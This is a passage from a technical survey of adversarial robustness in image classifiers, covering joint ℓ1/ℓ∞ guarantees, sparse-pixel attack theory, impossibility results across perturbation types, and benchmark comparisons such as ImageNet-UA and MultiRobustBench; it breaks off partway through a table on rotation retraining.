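An ℓ1 ball can extend past an ℓ∞ ball along single coordinates, where the ℓ∞ guarantee is weakest. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, derive what follows if a classifier is robust in both balls. They assume the ℓ1 radius ε₁ lies between ε∞ and d times ε∞, where d is the number of coordinates, since otherwise one ball contains the other.

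The shortest ℓ2 change that reaches the edge of both balls sets one coordinate to ε∞ and spreads the rest of the ℓ1 budget evenly over the others. The guaranteed ℓ2 radius is therefore

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_\infty^2 + \frac{(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_\infty)^2}{d-1}}$$

For example, on CIFAR-10 with ε∞ = 0.03, close to the usual bound, and ε₁ = 12, the formula gives 0.218. The ℓ1 ball alone guarantees 12/√3072, or 0.217, so the ℓ∞ ball adds almost nothing.

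The guarantee is much better for an affine classifier, whose class scores are weighted sums of the pixels plus constants. The boundary between two classes is then flat, so if both balls are on the same side of it, their convex hull, which consists of all the line segments from one ball to the other, is too. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, the guaranteed ℓ2 radius becomes √(ε₁ε∞), which is 0.6 in the example. Croce and Hein give the exact formula for every norm between ℓ1 and ℓ∞. In ℓ2, the hull increases the guaranteed radius by a factor of up to 3.8 for MNIST (784 coordinates) and 5.3 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 coordinates).

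Most networks in this literature use ReLU functions, which make the network affine inside each of many small regions of input space. The better guarantee therefore holds only within the region around an image, and Croce and Hein trained networks to enlarge these regions. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) treats the result as a rule of thumb for ReLU networks in general.

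Joint robustness would also cover some sparse attacks. Changing k colour pixels moves a picture an ℓ1 distance of at most 3k, so an ℓ1 radius of 12 covers any change to four pixels but not every change to five. Joint robustness does little against shifts, however. In the example from the first section, moving the one-pixel-wide stroke sideways changes the picture by 40 in ℓ1 and 1 in ℓ∞, so the shifted picture is outside both balls.

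### Two changes among 20 hyperplanes

Containment does not establish whether networks err on sparse changes. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* that we should expect such errors however a network is trained.

The argument begins with a simpler kind of classifier, built from m hyperplanes in a space of n coordinates. For each hyperplane i, the value aᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive on one side and negative on the other. Together, the m signs identify the cell containing x, and the classifier can assign any label to each cell. Twenty hyperplanes can create 2²⁰ cells, a little over a million.

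Put the coefficients in a matrix M with one row per hyperplane and one column per coordinate. Changing coordinate j by some amount adds that multiple of column j to all m values. Shamir and colleagues prove that an attacker can get from any point in one cell to some point in a second cell by changing at most k coordinates if a weighted sum of at most k columns has exactly the signs of the second cell. To see why, let d be the change with those weights and scale it by c:

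$$M(x + c\,d) + b = (Mx + b) + c\,Md$$

As c grows, the last term outweighs the first, and every value ends up with the sign the attacker wants.

It remains to count the sign patterns that a few columns can produce. With one column, the attacker needs a column that already has the right 20 signs, so n has to be about a million. An attacker who can combine two columns needs far fewer coordinates. As the two weights go once around the full circle of positive and negative values, each of the m values changes sign twice, so the pair produces 2m patterns, or 40 in this case. With 250 coordinates there are 31,125 pairs, which produce about 1.2 million patterns, counting repeats, compared with about a million cells.

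This is the basis for the claim that changing two coordinates is typically enough once n exceeds about 250, though it isn't a proof, because patterns from different pairs overlap. In experiments with random matrices, all pairs together covered about 35% of the patterns at n = 250, compared with about 70% if the pairs had been independent. Coverage rose quickly towards 100% as n increased. MNIST images have 784 coordinates, so two changes should usually be enough for 20 random hyperplanes.

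### Following a path with the same few pixels

Within each region of a deep ReLU network, a small change to the input changes the class scores linearly. Shamir and colleagues use this in an algorithm for a network with n inputs and m classes. Given a picture x and any picture y of the class the attacker wants, it works as follows:

1. Draw a straight line from x to y in input space. The network turns it into a bent path of straight segments in the space of the m scores, leading from the scores of x to the scores of y.
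2. Choose m + 1 input coordinates and freeze all the others at their values in x.
3. Compute how the scores respond to the free coordinates near the current point, and solve for a change that moves the scores along the path.
4. Move until the path bends or a ReLU switches on or off, then recompute and continue until the scores equal those of y.

For a single step with two classes and two free pixels, suppose that raising the first pixel by 1 changes the scores by (2, 1) and raising the second by 1 changes them by (1, −1). To change the scores by (−0.3, 0), the attacker solves 2a + b = −0.3 and a − b = 0 for the pixel changes a and b, and so lowers both pixels by 0.1.

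With m free coordinates, there are as many unknowns as scores, so the solution is unique if the equations are independent. The extra coordinate is for places where the path seems to reflect off a ReLU boundary. The solution leads across the boundary, but the equations change on the far side and the new solution leads back. With m + 1 free coordinates, many input changes produce the same change in the scores, so the algorithm can choose one that keeps going forward.

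The final picture has the same scores as y but differs from x in at most m + 1 coordinates. The search may take thousands of steps, but changing the same coordinate again doesn't increase the Hamming distance. A pixel that goes up by 5, down by 3 and up by 10 still counts as one changed pixel, although its ℓ2 distance from where it began is 12. The argument doesn't bound the ℓ2 distance, because many small steps can add up to a large change and nothing in the algorithm limits its size.

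### Eleven pixels, but not ten

Shamir and colleagues tested the algorithm on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units and a test accuracy of 95.72%. Because MNIST has ten classes, the predicted number of pixels was 11. They let the algorithm change only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images and ran 1,000 randomised attempts, stopping any that strayed from the path or exceeded 2,000 steps. Many attempts failed, but by changing the same 11 pixels in different ways, they made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. When they changed the 7 to be classified as a 3, all ten scores matched the target's to two decimal places. The algorithm found no successful change when limited to ten pixels.

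This failure shows that the algorithm needs the extra coordinate, but some ten-pixel changes may still fool the network. Matching all ten scores is much harder than causing an error, and CornerSearch, which accepts any wrong class with any scores, typically needed fewer pixels. m + 1 is therefore an upper estimate of how many pixels an attacker needs. It is very loose for ImageNet, where it comes to 1,001 coordinates.

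### Limits of the sparse argument

The algorithm allows pixel values from minus to plus infinity. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis therefore doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, show how much the limit on coordinate values matters. Their example is a linear classifier on d coordinates between −1 and 1, with no weight larger than 1/√d. Changing k coordinates by the maximum of 2 lowers the score by at most 2k/√d, so an attacker must change at least √d/2 coordinates to bring a score of 1 or more down to zero. That is 14 coordinates for an input the size of an MNIST picture and 28 for CIFAR-10. If the attacker may change only a fixed number of coordinates, at least one must go far out of range as d grows. However, their example has small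 weights everywhere. Galloway and colleagues showed with a linear model that ℓ∞ training can concentrate weight on a few pixels, and changing those pixels within the allowed range then lowers the score a lot.

General results also require changing more pixels when pixel values must stay in range. Shamir and colleagues cite a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues that keeps pixel values in range and holds for any classifier whose classes each fill a large share of the input space. The theorem requires changing on the order of √n pixels and doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong class results. The experiments with real attacks are therefore better evidence for few-pixel adversarial examples than this algorithm is.

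Shamir and colleagues have not proved that the search always reaches its target. Its steps could keep shrinking and converge to a point short of the target. Choosing directions at random avoided such points in the MNIST test, but whether it always can is an open question.

Their argument that the equations always have a solution also has a gap. It relies on a random matrix being singular with probability zero, but this matrix is singular whatever the weights if fewer than m ReLUs in some layer are active, because fewer than m numbers then pass through that layer. This could well happen in the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, because the black background leaves nearly all its threshold filters inactive, as Tramèr and Boneh also found. If the free pixels are black, the algorithm may have no usable direction to follow, even though CornerSearch fooled this network on every test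 picture.

Shamir and colleagues did not run the algorithm on any adversarially trained network. They call it a "natural conjecture" that sparse adversarial examples survive every defence that preserves the number of classes and the network's piecewise linearity, as adversarial training does. They later claim more strongly that such training "should have no effect on the existence of adversarial examples". This may hold if pixel values are unbounded. Within the legal range, training clearly has an effect, since ℓ∞ training lowered the number of pixels needed on MNIST and training on sparse attacks raised accuracy against them on CIFAR-10. Because the argument applies equally to all ReLU networks, it can't explain why some are easier to fool than others.

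They name two defences that fall outside the conjecture. One is a filter such as the median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood and breaks up the continuous path. The other adds random noise to the input, which makes the starting point uncertain.

### Later results for ℓ2 distance

Inspired by the 2019 paper, Daniely and Schacham prove a counterpart for ℓ2. They consider ReLU networks with random weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x, a change of ℓ2 length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the output, and such a change can be found by following the gradient.

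When an input x is scaled to length √d, where d is its dimension, the network's output is usually no larger than about √(ln d). The gradient stays above a fixed size throughout a neighbourhood of x, because only a few ReLUs switch there. Moving about √(ln d) along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign. In a small test, networks were trained to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original image.

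*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) removes the condition that layers shrink. It proves that adversarial examples exist for networks of fixed depth whose widths are polynomially related, because these networks compute nearly linear functions. Both results are about random weights, whereas adversarial training searches for unusual ones. The results therefore help explain why undefended networks are fragile, but they don't limit what training can achieve.

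*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) gives a geometric account of ℓ2 robustness in trained networks that bears on perturbations just past the training bound. In its model, natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Early in training, the boundary between classes settles very close to this surface. Later training pushes shallow dimples into the boundary, so that it passes just below one class and just above the other. An attack moves an image a short distance off the surface and through the nearest dimple.

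On this account, adversarial training only deepens the dimples. If the boundary was at distance ε, training on pictures perturbed by 2ε pushes it about 2ε further away. A slightly larger perturbation in the same direction should then fool the network again, which fits the losses in accuracy just beyond the training bound. The evidence for this is thin. The three researchers illustrate it with a network trained on a synthetic two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. They also acknowledge that adversarial training changes the direction of the shortest path across the boundary, which then runs partly along the surface, towards pictures that resemble the other class.

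### A task where ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness exclude each other

The discussion so far concerns whether ℓ∞ robustness also protects against other attacks. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for one artificial task, no classifier, however trained, can have both kinds of robustness.

The task, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. A single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting y, but the sum of all d is informative.

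Let p₀ be 95%, d be 400 and α be 2, so that η is 0.1. For label +1, the sum of the weak features has mean 40 and standard deviation 20, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time. The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by 2η, here 0.2. The ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 0.2 | ℓ1 attack, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
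| Sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.1% |

Shifting every feature by 0.2 can't make a strong feature of 1 negative, but it moves the sum of the weak features by 80. A total change of 2 across all features is enough to reverse the strong feature, but it barely affects the sum of the weak ones.

This conflict applies to every classifier. If the ℓ∞ attacker shifts all the weak features of an example with label +1 down by 2η, the strong feature still follows the distribution for +1, but the weak ones now follow the distribution for −1. The ℓ1 attacker can produce exactly the same distribution by reversing the strong feature of an example with label −1. A classifier can't tell the two cases apart, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. The classifier's accuracies under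 these two attacks therefore always add up to 1, and stronger attacks within the same limits can only lower them. Its average accuracy across the two attack types is thus no higher than that of a classifier that always answers +1.

### Hiding the strong feature among its neighbours

To model rotations and translations, Tramèr and Boneh arrange the features in a two-dimensional grid and draw the strong one from a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1/α. The weak features are interchangeable, so the only effect of a rotation or shift is to swap the strong feature with the feature at one of N nearby positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give N = 49.

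This is enough to mislead a classifier that relies on the strong feature. Weak features vary so widely that, among 49 of them, some will probably have a value typical of the strong feature for the wrong class. The attacker moves one of those into the strong feature's place, and the real strong feature becomes hard to distinguish from the weak ones around it. The result looks almost like an ℓ∞-attacked example of the other class. The match is imperfect, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

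They also estimate the bound numerically for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier keeps its error below 10% under the ℓ∞ attack, and another does so under the spatial attack (rotations and shifts). But any single classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least about 42.5%. For example, a classifier with 8% error under the ℓ∞ attack must have at least about 77% error under the spatial attack.

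The same framework explains why, in the earlier experiments, mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations helped the attacker more than mixing it with ℓ1 noise. For a linear classifier, a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise changes the score by a weighted average of the changes each would cause at full strength, so it can't do more damage than the stronger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers on their artificial data, mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations does more damage than either attack alone, provided the strong feature has the largest weight.

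### What impossibility requires

These theorems assume much more than a difference between two norm balls. The task has only two sources of evidence, and each attack can completely erase one of them. The results also depend on the sizes of the attacks. If the ℓ1 budget in the first theorem fell from 2 to 0.9, the attacker could no longer reverse the strong feature, and a classifier that relied on it would keep 95% accuracy under both attacks.

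The spatial theorem also requires that a moved feature be indistinguishable from noise. In a photograph, however, neighbouring pixels move together, and a shape remains recognisable in its new position. People can read a digit after a small shift and usually after ℓ∞ noise, so human vision is at least one classifier that handles both. Daniely and Schacham similarly argue that the interesting cases are those where some robust classifier exists, since adversarial examples are puzzling only because people aren't fooled.

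Tramèr and Boneh suggest that current networks rely on superficial statistics that resemble the features in the artificial task, a hypothesis that only retraining experiments can test. They don't claim that their result makes such failures inevitable on real data. Networks trained on both kinds of attack achieve partial robustness to both, although usually less to each than networks trained on that attack alone.

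### Random rotations and built-in symmetry

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, in *Can we have it all?* (2021), prove a related result for random rotations and shifts instead of the worst ones. Their weak features follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, so that moving the pattern matters. The strong feature stays in place, like the centre pixel of a rotating picture, and is right with probability p. Let A be the accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of size 4/√d and R the accuracy under random shifts. For every classifier,

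$$A \;\leq\; 1 - \frac{1-p}{p}\,R$$

They conclude that the two kinds of robustness can't both be high, but this depends heavily on p. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has accuracy p under both the noise and the shifts, because the noise is too weak to reverse that feature and the shifts don't change it. If p is 0.9, both accuracies are 90%, and A can still be as high as 89.4% when R is raised to 95%. If p is 0.6, the same R would limit A to 36.7%.

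The theorem also doesn't show that ℓ∞ robustness harms spatial robustness. As Kamath and colleagues observe in their *Supplementary Material*, an ℓ∞ attack of this size can reproduce each of the shifts, so a classifier's accuracy under random shifts is at least as high as its accuracy under attack. The conflict is the older one between accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness, and they prove the theorem by applying that conflict to each shift and averaging. In their experiments on real images, each kind of robustness declined gradually as training increased the other, and they acknowledge that the theory doesn't yet explain this.

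Some networks tolerate shifts by design. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, study shifts that wrap around the edge of the frame. A linear classifier that ignores all such shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the picture's average brightness. Suppose pictures of one class have 20 white pixels out of 784 and pictures of the other have 25. Brightening every pixel by 0.0032 moves a picture from the first class to the midpoint between the two classes. Singla and colleagues extend the result to some simple cases in which very wide networks also produce linear boundaries.

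Deep networks can use more than average brightness in real images, and built-in symmetry doesn't always make them less robust. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers, whose outputs rotate or rescale with the image, made ordinary convolutional networks more resistant to adversarial attacks without adversarial training. The approach still needs testing on larger datasets and a wider range of attacks, but the result is evidence against the idea that symmetry and robustness conflict in every architecture.

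## Studies that compare many attacks on many models

Most of the experiments so far test one kind of attack on a few networks. Larger studies test many attacks, at many strengths, on many networks. Their results are more favorable to ℓ∞ training than those of the single-attack experiments, because they show that it protects against some changes absent from training. But the protection is uneven, and it often fails almost completely against the worst attack in the set.

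### How a transfer matrix works

A transfer matrix is a table of each network's accuracy under each attack. Each row is a network trained against one kind of perturbation at one strength, and each column is an attack of one kind and strength. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built one for 32 attacks of five types in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*.

A single cell means little until one knows how an undefended network does under the same attack, and how well a network can do if it trains on that attack directly. In a follow-up, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured the second quantity. Direct training kept at most 40.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise of 16/255, but 64.7% under the strongest version of an artificial fog. If some other network scores 35% on both, it has reached 87% of the attainable accuracy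 against the noise and only 54% against the fog. They turn this comparison into a score for a network M against an attack A:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at size εₖ, and ATA is the best accuracy any network of a fixed architecture reached at that size by training on A.

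The sum runs over six sizes because transfer can look good or bad depending on which single size is used. In the example below, the first row shows their ATA values for elastic deformation, which warps the picture smoothly. The second row shows values for an invented network that trained on something else.

| Size of elastic attack | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best direct training | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
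| Invented network | 84% | 80% | 55% | 25% | 5% | 0% |

This network would score 97 if tested at only the two smallest sizes, 6 at only the two largest, and 62 at all six. A tester who used only the two smallest would conclude that robustness transfers almost perfectly.

Both mistakes are easy to make with real networks. Kang and colleagues plot results for an ℓ2-trained network that seems to resist small elastic deformations well but fails under large ones. In their earlier study, they deliberately made the opposite mistake by leaving out the weak elastic attacks. In the remaining matrix, training on other perturbations seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks. The full matrix shows that it does protect against the weak ones.

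Their rule is to start at the attack size where a network trained directly against the attack is about as accurate on clean pictures as a normal one. They then increase the size until the attack defeats even direct training, or until the pictures would confuse people. At the largest sizes, some of the errors may again occur because the attack has changed the correct label.

### Elastic training and ℓ2 training

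The first study used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 100 ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. Besides ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, it included elastic deformation and a "JPEG" attack. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to describe small patches of an image, and limits the largest change to any coefficient. The elastic attack resembles the stAdv attack of Xiao and colleagues, but sets a hard limit of ε on the displacement it picks for each pixel in each direction. It then blurs the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together.

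All the attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so the accuracies are not comparable with those in earlier sections. Kang and colleagues doubt that their gradient-based elastic attack finds the worst deformation, even with 100 steps. Gradient search did badly on rotations and shifts, so accuracy under the elastic attack may overstate the networks' robustness.

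Robustness to elastic deformation transferred poorly. Training with a deformation of 4 or more raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered it against every other attack. The paper concludes that training against one perturbation type can hurt robustness to others.

In the follow-up, raising the elastic training size from 2 to 8 lifted the elastic score from 68 to 91 but lowered the ℓ∞ score from 37 to 31. A network with no adversarial training had an ℓ∞ score of 7.3. Elastic training therefore helped a good deal against ℓ∞ noise, but training on stronger deformations than necessary reduced that benefit.

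Their other main finding is that ℓ2 training may be a better choice than ℓ∞ training. On a 0-to-255 pixel scale, they matched ℓ∞ bounds from 1 to 16 with ℓ2 bounds from 300 to 4,800. At every bound where ℓ∞ training was useful, the ℓ2-trained network was slightly less accurate against ℓ∞ attacks than its ℓ∞-trained counterpart, and more accurate against everything else.

As on MNIST, the reason may be that ℓ2 training includes large changes to single pixels. Here an ℓ2 bound of 1,200 lets an attacker turn seven pixels from black to white.

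### ImageNet-UA and attacks kept out of training

The follow-up introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of "unforeseen" attacks, meaning attacks that the defender should not train on. The first version has six: ℓ1 noise, elastic deformation, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which covers the picture with striped patterns. The attacker chooses the details, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes, to cause as many errors as possible. The final score is the plain average of the six UAR scores. Kang and colleagues tested 48 adversarially trained networks, including these:

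| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average, six unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Training at 4/255 triples the average score against attacks the network wasn't trained on. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that norm-bounded training transfers. The best method tested that doesn't use adversarial examples, AugMix, mixes randomly altered copies of each picture. It raised the average only from 13.2 to 23.2.

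Raising the ℓ∞ training bound beyond 8/255 makes the network worse at everything except ℓ∞ attacks. Between 4/255 and 32/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 16 points while the unforeseen average falls by more than 10, so a tester who ran only ℓ∞ attacks would think the network had improved. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the decline. A network that misclassifies clean images also misclassifies attacked ones, but the network trained at an ℓ2 bound of 4,800 has even lower clean accuracy and still has an unforeseen average of 50.5.

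The table also supports ℓ2 training. At a bound of 1,200, the ℓ2-trained network matches the ℓ∞ score of the network trained at 4/255. Its average on unforeseen attacks is 4.5 points higher, and its clean accuracy is 1.6 points lower. But an average near 50 is well below what is possible, since networks trained directly on one of these attacks scored above 80 against it, and often above 90. ℓ2 training also didn't substantially improve robustness to fog.

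### The revised ImageNet-UA

*Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023) changed the benchmark considerably, announcing eighteen new attacks. In a revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues describe nineteen attacks in total and use eight for the main score. The main set drops ℓ1 noise and fog and adds wood (a pattern of concentric rings), glitch (horizontal bars with shifted colours), kaleidoscope (coloured polygons laid over the picture) and pixel (coarse blocks). The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under the eight attacks at medium strength. A study with human viewers was meant to confirm that attacks at this strength don't change the picture's meaning.

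UA2 no longer divides by what direct training can achieve. This makes it easier to read as an accuracy, but a low figure could now mean either that robustness fails to transfer or that the attack is hard for any model to resist. The next table gives accuracies in percent for some of the networks. The ℓ∞ attack has a bound of 4/255.

| Network and training | Clean | ℓ∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Elastic | Kaleidoscope |
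|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 11.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 23.8 | 2.5 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, normal | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 16.1 |
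| DINOv2 ViT-large, normal | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 42.6 | 46.2 |

Kaufmann and colleagues list results for each attack on ten networks. Two ℓ∞-trained networks have the second and third highest average accuracies, behind DINOv2, a large transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures. They also rank second and third by accuracy under their worst attack, but with only 8.1% and 2.5%. An ℓ∞-trained network can therefore rank near the top and still classify very few images correctly when an attacker adds coloured polygons.

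The three ResNet-50 rows give a fairer comparison of training methods than the others because the architecture is the same. In these rows, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under elastic deformation from 4.4% to 11.8%. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 rotation experiments, where the gains were small at best.

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, but the ℓ2-trained network's higher average (13.9% against 10.0%) comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2-trained one 10.2%. The first study is better evidence for ℓ2 training, because there the advantage appeared against several attack types and over a range of bounds.

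### MultiRobustBench

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) went further in testing different strengths, running nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 defended models, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. The attacks include norm-bounded noise, colour changes, stAdv, elastic deformation, JPEG, and changes limited by a learned measure of perceptual distance.

Their "competitiveness ratio" again compares a model h with the best accuracy attainable against each attack P, estimated by adversarial training. It has one version for the average and one for the worst case:

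$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}} = 100 \times \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}$$

Suppose direct training reaches 80% against one attack and 50% against another, and a model scores 72% and 5% against the same attacks. Its ratios are 90 and 10, so its average is 50 and its worst case is 10.

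Another measure, the "stability constant", is the steepest change in accuracy per unit of attack strength near the attacks used in training. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues would do badly on this measure, because its accuracy fell by about 9.5 points for each 0.01 increase in attack strength just past its training bound.

Dai and colleagues found that existing defences had improved average performance, but in the worst case all 16 models did worse than random guessing. A classifier can do worse than chance because the attacker sees how it responds and alters each picture to cause an error. The test is harsh, since a model can fail it because of one attack at one of 180 settings, and stronger settings make failure more likely. But the result covers every defended model they tried, including those whose training was meant to resist several attacks.

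The benchmark does not include a search over rotations and shifts of the whole image. Dai and colleagues regard global changes such as rotation as weaker than attacks that optimise every pixel. That view is hard to reconcile with the grid search of Engstrom and colleagues, which reduced the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network to about the same level as stAdv did for a similar network.

### ℓ∞ fine-tuning across 40 pretrained networks

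Practitioners often adapt a pretrained network to their own data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, from 19 architectures with 5 to 90 million parameters. Each was adversarially fine-tuned on six small datasets, including images of flowers, cars and satellite views, with two training losses and three ways of updating the weights. The ℓ∞ bound was always 4/255.

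The 23 test perturbations are 12 norm-bounded attacks and 11 common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. The 12 attacks are the four parts of AutoAttack, each run under an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255, an ℓ2 bound of 2 and an ℓ1 bound of 75. The study combines the results for all 23 into four accuracies, one per norm and one for corruptions, and adds clean accuracy as a fifth. The program apparently switches attacks from one picture to the next, so it tests each picture against one part of AutoAttack instead of the worst of the four. If so, the accuracies are higher than the usual AutoAttack procedure would give.

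Robustness can transfer well under these conditions. The best configuration was a ConvNeXt-base network with ordinary supervised pretraining on a large version of ImageNet, fine-tuned for 50 epochs with TRADES. It averaged 66% accuracy over the six datasets and five conditions. On two of the datasets, the best configurations stayed above 80% in every condition, despite training only on ℓ∞ noise. The ℓ1 condition is also nontrivial, since its budget of 75 can turn 25 pixels from black to white.

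But the outcome varies widely with the starting point. The weakest of the 80 combinations of network and loss averaged about 9% after the same 50 epochs. Larger networks generally did better, and convolutional ones came first on all six datasets. On ImageNet-UA, however, the ℓ∞-trained transformer does better than the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt of similar clean accuracy, so the advantage of convolutional networks may not hold for other attacks or for larger training sets. Each configuration also had the same tuning budget of 140 minutes, which may favour networks that are quick to tune.

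Adversarially pretrained networks ranked highest when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, but the best average was then about 26%. With 50 epochs, the best of them ranked ninth. Whether robust pretraining helps therefore depends on how much computation is available for fine-tuning.

The study also tests whether networks that do well in one condition do well in the others. It ranks the 80 combinations under each condition and correlates the rankings. The average correlation was 0.795 overall, 0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones. This is partly expected, because a network that has learned the classes well will do better under nearly any change. A high correlation also does not measure how accurate the networks are, since it would be perfect even if every network fell to between 1% and 5% under ℓ1 noise but kept its place in the order.

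Clean accuracy correlated most strongly with accuracy on corrupted images and least with accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1 attacks were the closest of the tested conditions to a sparse attack, so good accuracy on clean or blurred images is a poor predictor of accuracy under sparse attacks.

### What an average can hide

The single-attack experiments and the large comparisons disagree less than their main findings suggest. ℓ∞ training helps against other norm-bounded noise and against weak versions of quite different attacks, but the benefit shrinks or disappears as those attacks get stronger. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made networks easier to fool with shifts or changes to a few pixels, but the ResNet-50 results show no similar harm. However, neither ImageNet-UA nor the 2025 guide includes the rotation-and-shift grid or an attack that limits the number of changed pixels, so they can't overturn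 the direct evidence on those two attacks.

The average also depends on which attacks are included. Adding more attacks that resemble ℓ∞ noise would raise the score of an ℓ∞-trained network without making it safer. Networks with similar averages can also resist different attacks. In the revised ImageNet-UA, the ℓ∞-trained ConvNeXt scores 22.3 and the larger, normally trained one scores 19.2. The ℓ∞-trained network keeps 39% accuracy under JPEG attacks but almost none under kaleidoscope attacks, while the normally trained one keeps none under JPEG attacks and 16% under kaleidoscope attacks.

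Even the lowest accuracy in a row can overstate a network's robustness. Suppose a network labels 60% of pictures correctly under each of two attacks, so that the average and the minimum are both 60%. An attacker who can try both attacks on each picture succeeds whenever either one works, so the network's accuracy is between 20% and 60%, depending on how much the two sets of errors overlap.

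## Retraining experiments with wider sets of attacks

If a network fails on pictures that have been rotated or had a few pixels changed, its trainers can add those changes to the training attacks and train again. The retrained network usually resists the added changes better, but how much better depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training. Retraining this way also often lowers accuracy on clean pictures or under other attacks.

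### Random and worst-of-10 rotations

Engstrom and colleagues retrained their networks in two ways. Random augmentation, the simpler method, gives each training picture one random rotation and shift from the attacker's range. Worst-of-10 training draws ten random rotations and shifts, runs all ten versions of the picture through the network and trains on the one with the highest loss, as a rough substitute for the inner maximum of adversarial training. Worst-of-10 takes about six times as long as normal training because each update needs ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each.

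They also tried majority voting at test time. The program applies several random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the image size to the input, and returns the most common predicted label. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under the grid search, without and with the vote.

| Data and training | Clean | Grid | Clean, vote | Grid, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.31% | 26.02% | 98.71% | 18.80% |
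| MNIST, random | 99.53% | 95.79% | 99.41% | 95.32% |
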